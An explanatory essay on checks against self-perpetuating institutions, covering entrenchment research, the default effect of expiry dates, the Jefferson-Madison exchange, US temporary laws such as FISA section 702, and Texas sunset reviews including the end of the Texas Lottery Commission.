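# Sunset clauses, term limits and other checks on institutions that perpetuate themselves

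## Why institutions outlast their purpose, and what can be done about it

Governments, companies, churches and charities set up institutions for particular purposes, and some of those institutions continue after the purpose has ended or changed. Staff want to keep their jobs, beneficiaries want to keep their benefits, and an institution without an end date continues until somebody makes the effort to close it. Legislators, judges and the framers of constitutions have devised several checks on this tendency. A sunset clause ends a law, agency or rule on a set date unless someone with the authority renews it. A term limit caps how long or how often one person may hold an office. A charter, by which a state creates an organization and sets its powers, can run for a fixed number of years. Other rules limit how long a dead owner's wishes can govern property, and antitrust law lets courts restrain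 or break up dominant firms. Automated systems raise the problem in a newer form, because a program with access to money and accounts keeps running until someone stops it.

### Entrenchment and deserved survival

Institutions and officeholders become a problem when they are entrenched, meaning that they are hard to remove for reasons other than their present usefulness or support. A useful institution that people still support may last for centuries without causing concern. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) illustrates the difference by comparing Social Security, the US federal pension program, with laws against homicide. Homicide laws last because people keep wanting them, and nobody thinks of them as entrenched. Social Security may have lasted for the same reason. It is entrenched only if most voters today would not enact it again in anything like its current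 form, and a lobby that the program itself created stops them from changing it.

Entrenchment is hard to measure because the test is a hypothetical fresh vote. Levinson and Sachs also describe a second test, how hard an arrangement is to remove compared with how hard it was to create, which can give a different answer. For example, amending the US Constitution takes far more than a simple majority, but so did adopting it. Institutions also change what people want. Workers who have paid a pension tax for decades expect the pension, and may have saved less on their own because of it. Levinson and Sachs set this aside and take present preferences as given. That is a reasonable working rule for anyone designing a check, since the alternative is to guess what voters would have wanted if history had been different.

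Entrenchment can be good as well as bad. The sociologist Paul Starr, interviewed by Paul DiMaggio in *Democracy's Long Game*, uses the word neutrally, applying it to both the rule of law and inherited privilege. Constitutional rights and independent central banks are valuable partly because a temporary majority cannot easily undo them.

Political scientists once wrote as if government agencies were nearly immortal. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study found only 27 terminations among 421 US agencies. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that Kaufman had worked from the agencies that existed in 1923 and 1973, and so had missed any created and abolished in between. Lewis instead followed 426 agencies created from 1946 onward and found that 251 of them (59%) were gone by the end of 1997. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, in The Wilson Quarterly, also gives 59%, but Lewis's own article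 prints 62%.

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, also found that federal programs are often terminated or restructured. Their data covered all 2,059 programs established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. But a Niskanen Center discussion of the study puts the rate of outright termination at only about 1% a year during a program's first decade, with about 15% of programs gone within 20 years.

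These counts do not show that the bodies abolished were less useful than those that survived. Lewis found that an agency's risk rose when its political opponents gained power, and Berry and colleagues linked the survival of programs to partisan change in Congress. An agency can therefore be abolished while it is still useful if it has determined opponents, or last indefinitely if no party objects to it. Lewis also counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and function had all changed, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere.

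### How institutions persist without a plan

Starr distinguishes deliberate entrenchment from entrenchment that results from an institution's own effects. Franklin Roosevelt meant to entrench Social Security, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. The designers of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, seem not to have planned to entrench it, yet Levinson and Sachs judge it just as deeply entrenched.

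The simplest reason institutions outlast their purpose is that continuing requires no decision. Abolishing one takes a sponsor, time on a crowded agenda and votes, and somebody must first notice that it exists. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the official inventory of federal programs was still incomplete, omitting all defense and foreign assistance programs. The National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group that favors sunset laws, reports this finding in *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs*.

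Gains and costs also fall unevenly. If a program costs 100 million taxpayers a dollar each and pays 1,000 firms $100,000 each, every firm has reason to help pay for a lobbyist, while hardly any taxpayer has reason to write a letter. A policy can also create the interest group that defends it. Levinson and Sachs recount that Congress casually exempted existing coal-fired plants from strict new standards in the 1970 Clean Air Act, and that the exemption gave rise to an interest group that obstructed later pollution and climate measures. The tax deduction for mortgage interest created a constituency of homeowners and lenders, apparently by accident.

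Incumbents have advantages over challengers. Voters already know them, and incumbents sometimes write the election rules. Levinson and Sachs cite an estimate that in US states where one party controls the whole government, the electoral maps drawn there gave that party, on average, 6% more seats than maps drawn by its opponents would have.

Institutions gain assets as they age, such as buildings, budgets, expertise and friends on the committees that set their budgets. The political scientist Theodore Lowi, whom Lewis quotes, held that an agency's resources help it survive, and that the longer it has existed, the more likely it is to continue. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that over an agency's first 50 years the risk of termination was highest at about year five. This fits Lowi's claim but does not prove it, since politicians may be eliminating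 the weak agencies early. Private wealth can have the same effect on a far larger scale. By 1860, Starr notes, American investment in enslaved people exceeded all investment in railroads and manufacturing, and slaveholders sought power over the national government to protect it. Saint-Paul (2022), in *Book Review*, a discussion of Starr's work, draws the general lesson that crises come when an entrenched arrangement stays in place after the balance of power has shifted.

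Those with the most to lose may also help make the decision. State legislators have been reluctant to limit their own terms, and in most US jurisdictions voters could impose limits only through ballot measures that bypassed the legislature. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) records presidents who amended or replaced constitutions to stay in office.

### The default rule

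A default rule determines what happens if nobody acts. Gersen (2007) observes in *Temporary Legislation* that the only formal difference between permanent and temporary laws is that permanent laws continue by default and temporary laws end. This matters because lawmaking has many veto points, which are people or bodies whose consent a decision needs to pass.

Suppose a proposal must pass four veto points, such as a committee, two legislative chambers and a president, and each has a 60% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. All four will agree about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). A permanent agency therefore survives a repeal proposal about 87% of the time. An otherwise identical agency with an expiry date needs all four to agree to its renewal, so it survives only about 13% of the time. The whole gap of 74 percentage points comes from the default, which is what happens to the agency if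 any of the four refuses.

When the first US Congress debated whether a tariff act should expire, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an expiry date, the president or a single chamber could block the act's repeal. James Madison had proposed the expiry clause, and Congress adopted it.

The 13% is not a forecast. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky popularized this kind of multiplication in *Implementation*, where it implied that a federal program needing many approvals would hardly ever succeed. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) concluded that this result depended on the model's assumptions and that the probabilities had no empirical basis.

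Real renewal rates are far higher than the 13% expected if four veto points each consented independently 60% of the time. An approaching expiry date prompts an agency's beneficiaries to lobby lawmakers who had previously ignored it. If that raises the chance of consent at each veto point from 60% to 95%, renewal passes 81% of the time. The veto points are not independent either. Where one party controls all four and its members decide alike, the chance of passage is 60%. Supporters can also try again after a defeat, and five independent attempts at 13% each give them about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Gersen adds that legislators may examine a renewal less closely than they would a new permanent law.

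The same reasoning applies to repeal, and some evidence supports it. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to be terminated under divided government, when different parties hold the presidency and Congress and those who can block a repeal are least likely to agree.

An expiry date shifts the burden of acting from an institution's opponents to its supporters. Well-organized supporters can often win renewal, so the institutions most at risk are those that few people will bother to defend. Some of these will be obsolete, but others will be useful bodies whose benefits are spread thinly over a large public. A designer who makes termination the default has to provide someone to argue for the useful ones.

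### Jefferson's nineteen years and Madison's reply

Thomas Jefferson made the most sweeping case for expiry dates in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789. He started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is a right to use property and take its income without owning it outright. He reasoned that if a man could charge his land with debts beyond his own lifetime, the land would come to belong to the dead, and that the same is true of a generation as a whole.

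To work out how long a generation may bind itself, Jefferson first imagined that all its members were born on one day, came of age together at 21 and died together 34 years later. At 21 they could contract debts for 34 years, but at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he then set the limit at the point when most of the adults alive at the time of a decision would be dead. To calculate it, he used a table of 23,994 deaths by age compiled by the French naturalist Buffon. In a society with that many births a year and those lifespans, 348,417 people would be over 21, and half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years. He concluded that no debt, law or constitution could bind the nation beyond that term.

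Jefferson anticipated the objection that the living can always repeal laws they dislike. "The power of repeal is not an equivalent," he wrote, because no government lets the majority have its way fairly and without impediment. Representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, and bribery corrupts them. This argument holds up better than the letter's arithmetic, which is based on how long voters live rather than how long a law stays useful. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, points out that much of the rest was commonplace at the time, including the principle that the earth belongs to the living.

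Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* on 4 February 1790, a few days after Jefferson's letter finally reached him. He argued that a constitution that lapsed every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, would stir up factions at each revision, and might leave the country with no government if renewal came late. He also disputed the premise of Jefferson's argument about public debts. The living inherit the dead's improvements as well as the bare earth, and they owe something in return. A debt incurred to repel a conquest benefits people not yet born, and 19 years may be too short to pay it off.

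Madison objected to expiry dates for ordinary laws on practical grounds. Most property rights depend on statutes, he argued, and if those statutes lapsed, people who wanted the old rights back would struggle violently with people who wanted to redraw them. Property would also lose value as the expiry date approached. Madison conceded that, because there are obstacles to passing laws, the power to repeal a law protects against oppression less well than the chance to refuse its renewal. But he added that the same obstacles would hinder the renewal of good laws, and the result could be anarchy.

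Rather than have laws expire, Madison relied on tacit assent, the doctrine that people who do not object to a law have accepted it. Without it, he argued, everyone who came of age would have to consent expressly to every existing law. Jefferson's table has 18,675 people reaching 21 each year. But people may stay silent about an entrenched institution because objecting is hopeless, and tacit assent counts their silence as support.

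Gersen thinks Madison's warning about instability is open to challenge. By the mid-1770s most colonial legislatures had committees to report on temporary laws due for renewal, and Congress has passed temporary laws ever since without anarchy. But this history doesn't test Madison's greatest fear, that all property law would lapse at once. He accepted expiry in particular cases, as the tariff clause shows. Together, the two men's arguments suggest a usable rule that expiry dates suit arrangements whose lapse would do limited harm, but are dangerous where people have lent, built or bought because they relied on an arrangement continuing.

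### The choices every check requires

Anyone who designs such a check has to decide what ends, when it ends, who decides on renewal, what happens if no decision is made, and what becomes of the assets and functions.

A check may end an organization, a legal power, a budget or one person's tenure, and ending one does not necessarily end the others. A term limit removes a president but leaves the powers of the office unchanged. Abolishing an agency does not repeal the statute it administers.

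A short sunset period means frequent renewals and gives an institution little time to show results, while a long one lets beneficiaries organize and assets build up. The US Constitution allows Congress to fund the army for no more than two years at a time, so that legislators must regularly vote in public on whether to keep one. If Carpenter and Lewis are right that the risk of termination peaks at about five years, a first review after twenty years may come too late to matter.

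The people who decide whether to renew something due to expire should not have posts or income that depend on the decision. But outsiders know less about the institution and may rely on its staff for facts. About half the US states passed sunset laws in the 1970s and early 1980s, and legislative committees carried out the reviews.

A law can let an institution continue unless opponents act to end it, or let it expire unless supporters act to renew it. It can also combine the two defaults. An agency's power to make new rules might lapse on the expiry date while rights people already hold under its old rules stay in force, which would address much of Madison's worry about property.

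Before an institution closes, someone must decide what happens to its assets and functions. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the US regulator of rail and truck rates, shut at the end of 1995. Government Executive's *Flattening Government* (2011) reports that the House and Senate had disagreed over whether to abolish the commission or shrink it, and settled the matter two days before the shutdown. By then the staff had fallen from 600 to 302 in a year and two-thirds of the office space was empty. The commission's remaining functions went to a new Surface Transportation Board. In the same period Congress ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency but moved most of its staff and work to the Geological Survey, whereas most of the Bureau of Mines' functions ended with the bureau. Those planning a closure must repeal the legal duty to do any work they want stopped, and name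 a successor for any they want continued, specifying who takes over the staff, records and money.

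## Writing an expiry date into a law

A sunset clause can be a single sentence, but its drafter has to decide what ends the law, how long it lasts, what would justify renewing it, who may renew it and for how long. Legislators sometimes add an expiry date to win over doubtful colleagues or make a tax cut look cheaper rather than to prompt a later review, and laws passed this way often become permanent.

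### The drafter's choices

A law can expire on a fixed date or when some event occurs. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) gives examples of both from US pandemic laws, in which some provisions ended on 30 September 2020 and others applied only "during the national emergency". A fixed date is certain, but the drafter has to guess how long the problem will last. Tying expiry to an event avoids that guess, but someone has to declare that the event has happened, and an official who gains powers from an emergency is a poor judge of when it is over. A drafter can combine the two, so that the powers end with the emergency or after a year, whichever comes first.

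The length of the term affects when people fight over the law. Gersen separates the political effort of enacting a law from the effort of defending it afterwards. Under a three-year law, opponents have little reason to campaign for repeal in the second year, because they can save their effort for blocking the renewal. Under a ten-year law, both sides behave at first as if it were permanent. Short terms therefore bring quiet years between frequent renewals that take a lot of effort, and Gersen finds no general reason to think that either temporary or permanent law takes less effort overall. If a job training program takes two years to enroll people and three more to affect their wages, a three-year term also forces a vote before anyone knows whether the program works.

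Legislators can renew a law with an ordinary sunset clause for any reason. A conditional sunset ends the law unless it passes some test, such as an evaluation showing that it achieved its purpose. Underhill and Ayres distinguish two versions, neither yet in wide use. In one, a good evaluation only permits renewal, and the law still lapses if legislators do nothing. In the other, a good evaluation keeps the law in force until legislators repeal it, so a single favorable result can make a temporary law permanent. In 2025, Manns proposed making sunsets depend on a later cost-benefit review. Conditional sunsets give the evaluator great power, so the drafter should name an evaluator who does not run the program, and should define success before the results are in.

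Even an honest evaluation can mislead, because people behave differently when they know that a law is temporary. Gersen points out that if Congress suspends a tax on capital gains for two years, investors may rush to sell in that window, making the measure look more powerful than a permanent cut would be. Firms may also put off costly changes that a temporary rule requires, hoping it will lapse, which would make the rule look weaker than it is. Legislators who took both results at face value would tend to keep the wrong laws. Legislators can learn more from temporary laws when the evidence comes from elsewhere, such as scientific research that continues during the term.

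The legislature usually decides whether to renew a law, by passing an ordinary bill. A drafter could require a larger majority for renewal, but this would let a minority end a law that most legislators want to keep. The requirement might also be ineffective in an ordinary statute, since a later majority could pass the same provisions again as a new law. A committee chair may let a useful law expire by never scheduling its renewal. Gersen describes a 1979 bill by Senator Edward Kennedy that addressed this problem for regulatory agencies. If the committees had not acted within a year, the president's proposals would have gone automatically to a vote in each chamber.

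Legislators who renew a law can give it a new expiry date or make it permanent. Permanence makes sense if the first term was an experiment that produced a clear answer, or a stopgap while they worked out a lasting policy. In 1988, for example, Congress made permanent a temporary law protecting retirees' medical benefits when their former employers went bankrupt. A new expiry date is safer when the worry is that officials will misuse a power, because good conduct in one period is weak evidence of good conduct in the next.

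The drafter must also decide what happens to business still under way when the law expires. The US Bankruptcy Act of 1800, which had a five-year term, allowed proceedings already begun under it to continue after it expired. Frank Fagan, a legal scholar who studies temporary legislation, has found that a law can influence behavior after it expires even without such a provision. For instance, a factory that has already installed a filter to comply with a rule may have little reason to remove it.

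### What waiting teaches, and who gains power

Gersen's main argument for temporary law is that legislators know more when they decide a second time than they did at first. Investors in new companies use the same method when they pay out money in stages and keep the option of stopping. Repeated decisions may also make lobbyists more honest, since a lobbyist who misleads a committee this year may need its help again in three years. These benefits are greatest when legislators are very uncertain. When the first decision was probably right, an expiry date adds the work of another vote and gives opponents an easy chance to end a good law.

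Better information does not guarantee a better decision. Congress extended a tax credit for employers who hired disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no influence on hiring, but it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Gersen concludes from a range of such cases that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm. He was judging from examples, because nobody had comprehensively compared temporary and permanent laws.

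Temporary laws also move power between legislatures. Today's majority decides what a future committee must spend time on, and in 1992 about 56% of congressional committee chairs said that expiring laws significantly constrained their agendas. But today's majority also exposes its policy to successors who may dislike it, so a majority that expects to lose power soon should prefer permanent laws. Congress as a whole gains power over government agencies, which have to keep legislators content to get their authority renewed. For this reason Gersen expects more temporary laws when one party holds Congress and the other the presidency.

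Gersen thinks temporary law should be the norm for newly recognized risks. After a disaster, people tend to overestimate the chance of another because vivid examples come easily to mind, and legislators find it hard to resist demands for action. An expiry date lets legislators act at once and decide whether to make the law permanent after the fear has subsided. It doesn't correct anyone's beliefs, and the approach depends on legislators reconsidering the law more calmly.

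The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 gives this argument mixed support. Early estimates put insured losses from the September 11 attacks at $30 billion to $60 billion, and the companies that insure insurers began to exclude terrorism from their contracts. Congress responded with a three-year program in which the federal government shared future losses, but the market had recovered significantly by the time the act passed. Gersen admits that the hearings were "something of an embarrassment" for the theory that repeated dealings make lobbyists candid. Insurers called terrorism uniquely uninsurable, and there was little discussion of how insurance interests had sought similar federal help with natural disasters in each of the three previous Congresses. When Congress first renewed the program, in 2005, it raised the level of losses at which federal help began. But it renewed the program again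 in 2007, 2015 and 2019, long after the shock that had justified it.

### Expiry dates as a way to win votes

Sponsors often offer a sunset clause as a concession. It gives opponents a second chance to defeat the law and the hope that a future deadlock will end it. In a study that Underhill and Ayres summarize, Fagan and Firat Bilgel took a random sample of 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 13% of the bills with a time limit became law, compared with 5% of the others. Fagan and Bilgel estimated that adding a sunset clause to a bill with no other time limit raised its chance of passing by about 60%. They could not tell from their data whose minds the clause had changed.

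Underhill and Ayres tested this in an experiment. In the fall of 2019, they recruited 1,639 US adults through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and paid them three dollars each. About 52% called themselves liberal, 34% conservative and 14% neither. Each participant read about one proposed federal law, meant either to reduce deaths from drug overdoses or to improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities.

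The experimenters randomly varied whether the proposal was liberal, conservative or neutral. The liberal versions legalized supervised drug-use sites or expanded Medicaid. The conservative versions increased the penalties for drug possession or required many Medicaid recipients to work or volunteer. The neutral versions trained police officers and paramedics to respond to overdoses or gave Medicaid recipients more information about their benefits. Every version of the overdose law and most versions of the Medicaid law funded research into whether the law worked.

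The experimenters also varied the ending. A third of participants read no sunset clause, a third read that the law would expire in five years unless Congress renewed it, and a third read that it would expire in five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked. The two topics, three political versions and three endings made 18 groups of about 91 people. Participants rated their support for the law on a seven-point scale.

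Underhill and Ayres predicted that sunset clauses would raise support for laws overall, and that they would reduce liberals' and conservatives' opposition equally to laws each group disliked. Neither prediction held. Across the whole sample, the clauses made no significant difference to support. They raised support for conservative laws, but not for liberal or neutral ones.

| Who rated which law | No sunset clause | Expires unless Congress renews | Expires unless certified effective |
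|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals rating conservative laws | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives rating liberal laws | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Liberals rating liberal laws | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives rating conservative laws | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Both kinds of clause significantly increased liberals' support for conservative laws but did not increase conservatives' support for liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, because one side concedes and gets nothing in return. Liberals' average support still stayed below the midpoint of the scale, so the clauses mostly weakened their opposition rather than turning it into support. Liberals who read a clause in a conservative law were also more likely to think the law would work and less likely to think Congress would keep it if it failed.

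The asymmetry needs replication before anyone relies on it. Underhill and Ayres had not predicted it, did not adjust for the many comparisons they made, and had designed the study to detect effects in the whole sample, not in subgroups. Some cells of the table contain fewer than 60 people. Both policy goals may also have mattered more to liberals, who gave them higher priority. Legislators know more than online volunteers about how often Congress renews expiring laws, and may be harder to persuade.

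The experiment does show how an expiry date can make a law more acceptable to some of its opponents. Whether they are right to accept it depends on the chance of renewal. Gersen values a permanent law that yields a benefit *v* every year at *v*/(1 − δ), where δ is today's value of one dollar due next year. A law that certainly lapses after *n* years is worth 1 − δⁿ of that amount. If δ is 0.95, a ten-year law is worth about 40% as much as a permanent one. The same calculation applies to the harm that opponents expect, so certain expiry removes about 60% of it. But if there is a 90% chance that Congress will make the law permanent after ten years, opponents should expect 94% of the harm (0.40 + 0.9 × 0.60), and the clause reduces it by only 6%. A legislator offered such a bargain should ask who will lobby for renewal and how similar laws have fared.

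### Four American laws

The 1994 federal ban on certain assault weapons had a ten-year term and expired in September 2004 despite proposals to extend it. Gersen cites news reports from the time that attributed this to lobbying by the National Rifle Association and election-year politics. The law required the attorney general to study the ban's effect on violent and drug-trafficking crime, but renewal did not depend on the findings. The ban expired by default because its supporters, whose benefit was a possible reduction in crime spread across the whole public, could not get a renewal through Congress.

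Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, allowed the FBI to obtain business records with an order from a secret court. Congress set it to expire at the end of 2005, along with about half of the act's other powers. Legislators could not agree on a renewal in time, so they passed a short extension and then renewed most of the powers in March 2006. Several more renewals followed before 2013, when the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using the section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public had therefore debated those renewals without knowing about the section's most important use. The power lapsed in 2015, and Congress restored it within days in a law that ended the bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020. The House and Senate passed different renewal bills that spring but never reconciled them.

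Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lasted longer before its renewal failed. It let intelligence agencies make US communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collected messages that Americans exchanged with those targets, and the FBI could search them without a warrant. Congress renewed the section in 2024 with 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026). The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Supporters and critics disagreed about how to interpret these numbers.

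Congress moved the next deadline from 20 April 2026 to 12 June. Attempts at another temporary extension then failed with opposition from both parties, as ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported. The section lapsed on 12 June, but the surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the law keeps existing court authorizations in force until they run out. Legislators and their aides say that the court had approved a year of surveillance in March. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group that favors stricter limits, calculates that the surveillance can continue until 17 March 2027. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the section. By early December Congress had not done so, and it was unclear whether the annual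 defense bill would include a renewal.

This provision protected intelligence work from an abrupt halt, but it also removed much of the pressure to act by the deadline. Once the authorization runs out, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would be a drastic change for a program with 349,823 targets in 2025. On 6 June, before the lapse, the chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. An expiry date limits little if a president can replace the expired power by order, so a drafter who wants a power to end should also prohibit its use under any other authority.

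The 2017 tax cuts had expiry dates for a different reason. Most of the individual income tax cuts were due to end in December 2025. Official estimates put the law's cost at $1.5 trillion over ten years. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, projected $2.2 trillion if the temporary provisions stayed in force. The lower figure helped the bill qualify for budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain bills by a simple majority. Underhill and Ayres note that the expiry dates therefore removed the need for compromise, which is the opposite of the use they tested.

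The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget predicted that legislators would probably renew the 2017 tax cuts, and in 2025 Congress made most of them permanent. Letting them lapse would have raised taxes on millions of households at once, and few politicians wanted the blame. Where budget rules reward expiry dates by counting a law's cost only until it expires, an official estimate should also give the cost of keeping the law in force, because the law may be renewed.

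None of these laws was kept or dropped because of an agreed finding about whether it worked. The weapons ban lapsed despite a required study. The tax cuts lasted because many people would have noticed their loss. The surveillance powers lapsed when legislators who wanted to renew them unchanged could not agree with those who wanted new limits.

### Signs that an expiry date is failing

Legislatures renew some laws without changing anything but the expiry date. This may be reasonable if the law is working, so a renewal should be judged by whether anyone examined the law. A committee that renews a program without an evaluation, a hearing or a comparison with alternatives takes up time and learns nothing. Hearings can be just as uninformative when secrecy keeps the public from knowing what officials do with the power, as happened with section 215.

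Repeated short extensions suggest that legislators are using the deadline to bargain rather than to review the law. A few extra weeks can help negotiators who are close to agreement, but that is too little time to produce new evidence about the law. Short extensions also make it easier to attach the renewal to a must-pass bill. In November 2026, more than 25 civil society groups objected to renewing section 702 through the defense bill, because this would avoid adequate debate and a separate vote. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar, whom Underhill and Ayres cite, adds that legislators can use an approaching expiry date to extract concessions from groups that would lose if the law lapsed, which gives those legislators a reason to keep it temporary whatever its merits.

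Uncertainty harms people who have to plan beyond the expiry date. Temporary tax credits for renewable energy may deter the long-term investment they are meant to encourage, because a wind farm takes years to plan and build. Communications companies also faced uncertainty in June 2026, when a U.S. surveillance power was about to lapse and some legislators feared that companies would stop handing over data and challenge their orders in court. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail. The Congressional Research Service found that the companies' duties and their protection from lawsuits both continued. A drafter can reduce this harm by requiring a decision a year before the law ends and by letting projects that qualified during the term keep their benefits afterwards.

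## Reviewing an agency before its expiry date

An expiry date forces legislators to decide an agency's future, but they may know little about the agency. Sunset reviews are meant to inform that decision. Before the date arrives, legislators or their staff examine whether the agency is still needed and how well it works, then recommend renewing, changing or abolishing it. Many of the states that adopted such reviews later gave them up, but Texas kept its own and has published detailed records of them.

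### The movement of the 1970s

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. Such a law sets a schedule of expiry dates for a group of agencies and requires a review before each one. Common Cause, a citizens' group that lobbies for more accountable government, campaigned for the idea in the states and in Congress. Its founding chairman, John Gardner, gave a US Senate subcommittee ten principles for sunset laws that year. He wanted agencies to end automatically every six or eight years unless legislators re-created them, with a competent study before each vote. He also wanted legislators to start with a few agencies and add others gradually, and to review agencies in the same field together so that they could merge some of them.

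Stephens (1982) reported for Common Cause, in *The Status of Sunset in the States*, that 35 states had passed sunset laws by the end of 1981. Ten of the laws covered only regulatory agencies, 15 also covered some other agencies, and ten covered every agency the legislature had created. Most states began with regulatory agencies, many of them small licensing boards. These were manageable to review, but license fees funded many of them, so closing them saved taxpayers little.

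Some legislatures took on too much at once. In 1977 the Alabama House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours. Arkansas legislators considered 136 agencies in 1979 and another 89 in 1981, and nearly repealed the law because of complaints about the time this took. North Carolina did repeal automatic termination in 1981, and took away its review commission's staff. Reviews of the bodies that regulate lawyers and doctors had come due that year, and both professions had lobbied hard against the recommendations. Legislators had also complained about the cost and time.

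South Carolina ended its sunset program in 1998, after legislators found that the reviews cost far more than the state gained by eliminating programs. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006), the state's auditors carried out 117 reviews over 20 years and recommended 15 terminations, but only two minor agencies ended. Making termination the default had little effect there because legislators renewed nearly every agency, including most of those the auditors wanted to close. The cost comparison left out any improvements at the agencies that survived.

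In a 2001 survey cited by the Center for Effective Government, 32 of the 45 states that responded had tried sunset reviews, and half of those had dropped them. South Dakota suspended its reviews in 1979 and Mississippi's law ended in 1984, according to the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*. Florida repealed its law in 2011, but Nevada set up a new review committee the same year. In *Sunset Legislation in the States*, Baugus and Bose (2015) suggest, without testing the idea, that states may have repealed their laws because the first rounds of review dealt with the worst waste and left later rounds with less to find.

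### The Texas procedure

Texas passed its sunset law in 1977. A 12-member Sunset Advisory Commission of five senators, five representatives and two members of the public oversees the reviews and hires its own staff. The law bars lobbyists and anyone regulated by an agency under review from the public seats. Legislators who have served a full four-year term cannot be reappointed for the next one. The commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 agencies and other entities due for review over 12 years, an average of 22 every two years.

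The review begins with a self-evaluation in which the agency describes its purpose, programs, performance and problems. Agencies due to expire in September 2027 had to submit theirs by September 2025. Agencies seldom argue for their own abolition. The Texas Lottery Commission (2023), for example, said its functions were still needed. The self-evaluation is therefore more useful as a source of facts for the reviewers to check than as a judgment on whether the agency should continue.

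The sunset commission's staff then study the agency independently. They consult the state's auditor and budget officials and invite confidential comments from anyone the agency affects, so a license holder can criticize a licensing board without the board finding out. The law requires the staff to consider, among other things, what problem the agency was meant to solve, how far it has solved it, whether a less restrictive method would work, and whether another agency does the same job. Legislators have since added a question about how the agency uses and oversees AI systems. The staff publish their findings and recommendations in a report.

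The commission then holds a public hearing, where the agency responds to the report and anyone may testify. The commission meets again to vote on its recommendations, and it can drop the staff's proposals or add its own. It can order some management changes directly, but only the legislature can change the law.

Staff and legislative attorneys draft those changes into a bill that also renews the agency for up to 12 years. The bill goes through both chambers like any other, and legislators can rewrite it and the governor can veto it.

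If no bill passes, the agency loses its legal basis on 1 September but may keep operating with full powers for one more year. When that year ends, its rules expire and the state takes back its unspent money. Its property and records go to the comptroller (the state's chief financial officer) or to an agency the governor chooses. Its debts and contracts remain valid, and the governor must name another agency to honor them. This protects people who relied on the agency, as Madison wanted. The governor may also name an agency to administer any of the old agency's laws that are still in force.

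Some bodies under review, including river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution, cannot lapse. In its report to the 2025 legislature, the Sunset Advisory Commission (2025) noted that nine of the 12 entities it had reviewed were exempt from abolition. It recommended renewing the other three, including the Texas Lottery Commission, with improvements.

### How the Lottery Commission ended

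The Texas Lottery Commission had run the state lottery for three decades and also regulated charitable bingo. Sunset staff reviewed it for nearly seven months and published their report in May 2024. The sunset commission found that the agency's governing board was often passive about planning and rulemaking and had no clear vision for the agency. In January 2025 the staff added a second study, the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Texas Lottery Commission Staff Evaluation* (2025), on the agency's leadership and on lottery couriers, companies that buy tickets for customers who order online.

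By then legislators were angry about a drawing in April 2023, in which one group bought 99% of the 25.8 million possible number combinations and won a $95 million jackpot. In February 2025 a customer won $83.5 million with a ticket bought through a courier. A commissioner resigned that month, and the executive director followed in April. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that legislators left both bills to renew the agency untouched for months, and that the House removed the lottery's funding from its draft budget.

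In May a senator introduced a different bill, which let the agency expire and moved its work to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. The Senate passed it unanimously. The House rejected, by 71 to 58, an amendment that would have ended the lottery as well, then passed the bill by 110 to 29. The main reason legislators gave for keeping the lottery was that it helps fund schools.

The Lottery Commission ceased to exist on 1 September 2025. Most of its almost 300 employees kept the same jobs in the same offices, according to The Texas Tribune's *Spared from dissolution, Texas Lottery gets a second chance under new management* (2025). The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis S.B. 3070* lists what the bill transferred, including the old agency's rules, licenses, contracts, money, property and unfinished investigations. But several senior officials had already left, a different board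 took charge, and the new law banned couriers and limited how many tickets one person could buy. In the year that followed, the lottery raised $1.85 billion for education and veterans' services, its fifth-largest contribution ever, according to Kite's *Texas Lottery generates $1.85 billion for state programs in first fiscal year* (2026).

The review was only partly responsible for this result. The sunset commission had recommended renewal, and the jackpots did more than the staff reports to turn legislators against the agency. With such large majorities, legislators could have abolished a permanent agency too. But the expiry date forced them to act that year, because without a new law both the agency and its legal authority to run the games were in doubt. Those who wanted the lottery's money for schools therefore had to accept new restrictions to get a bill through.

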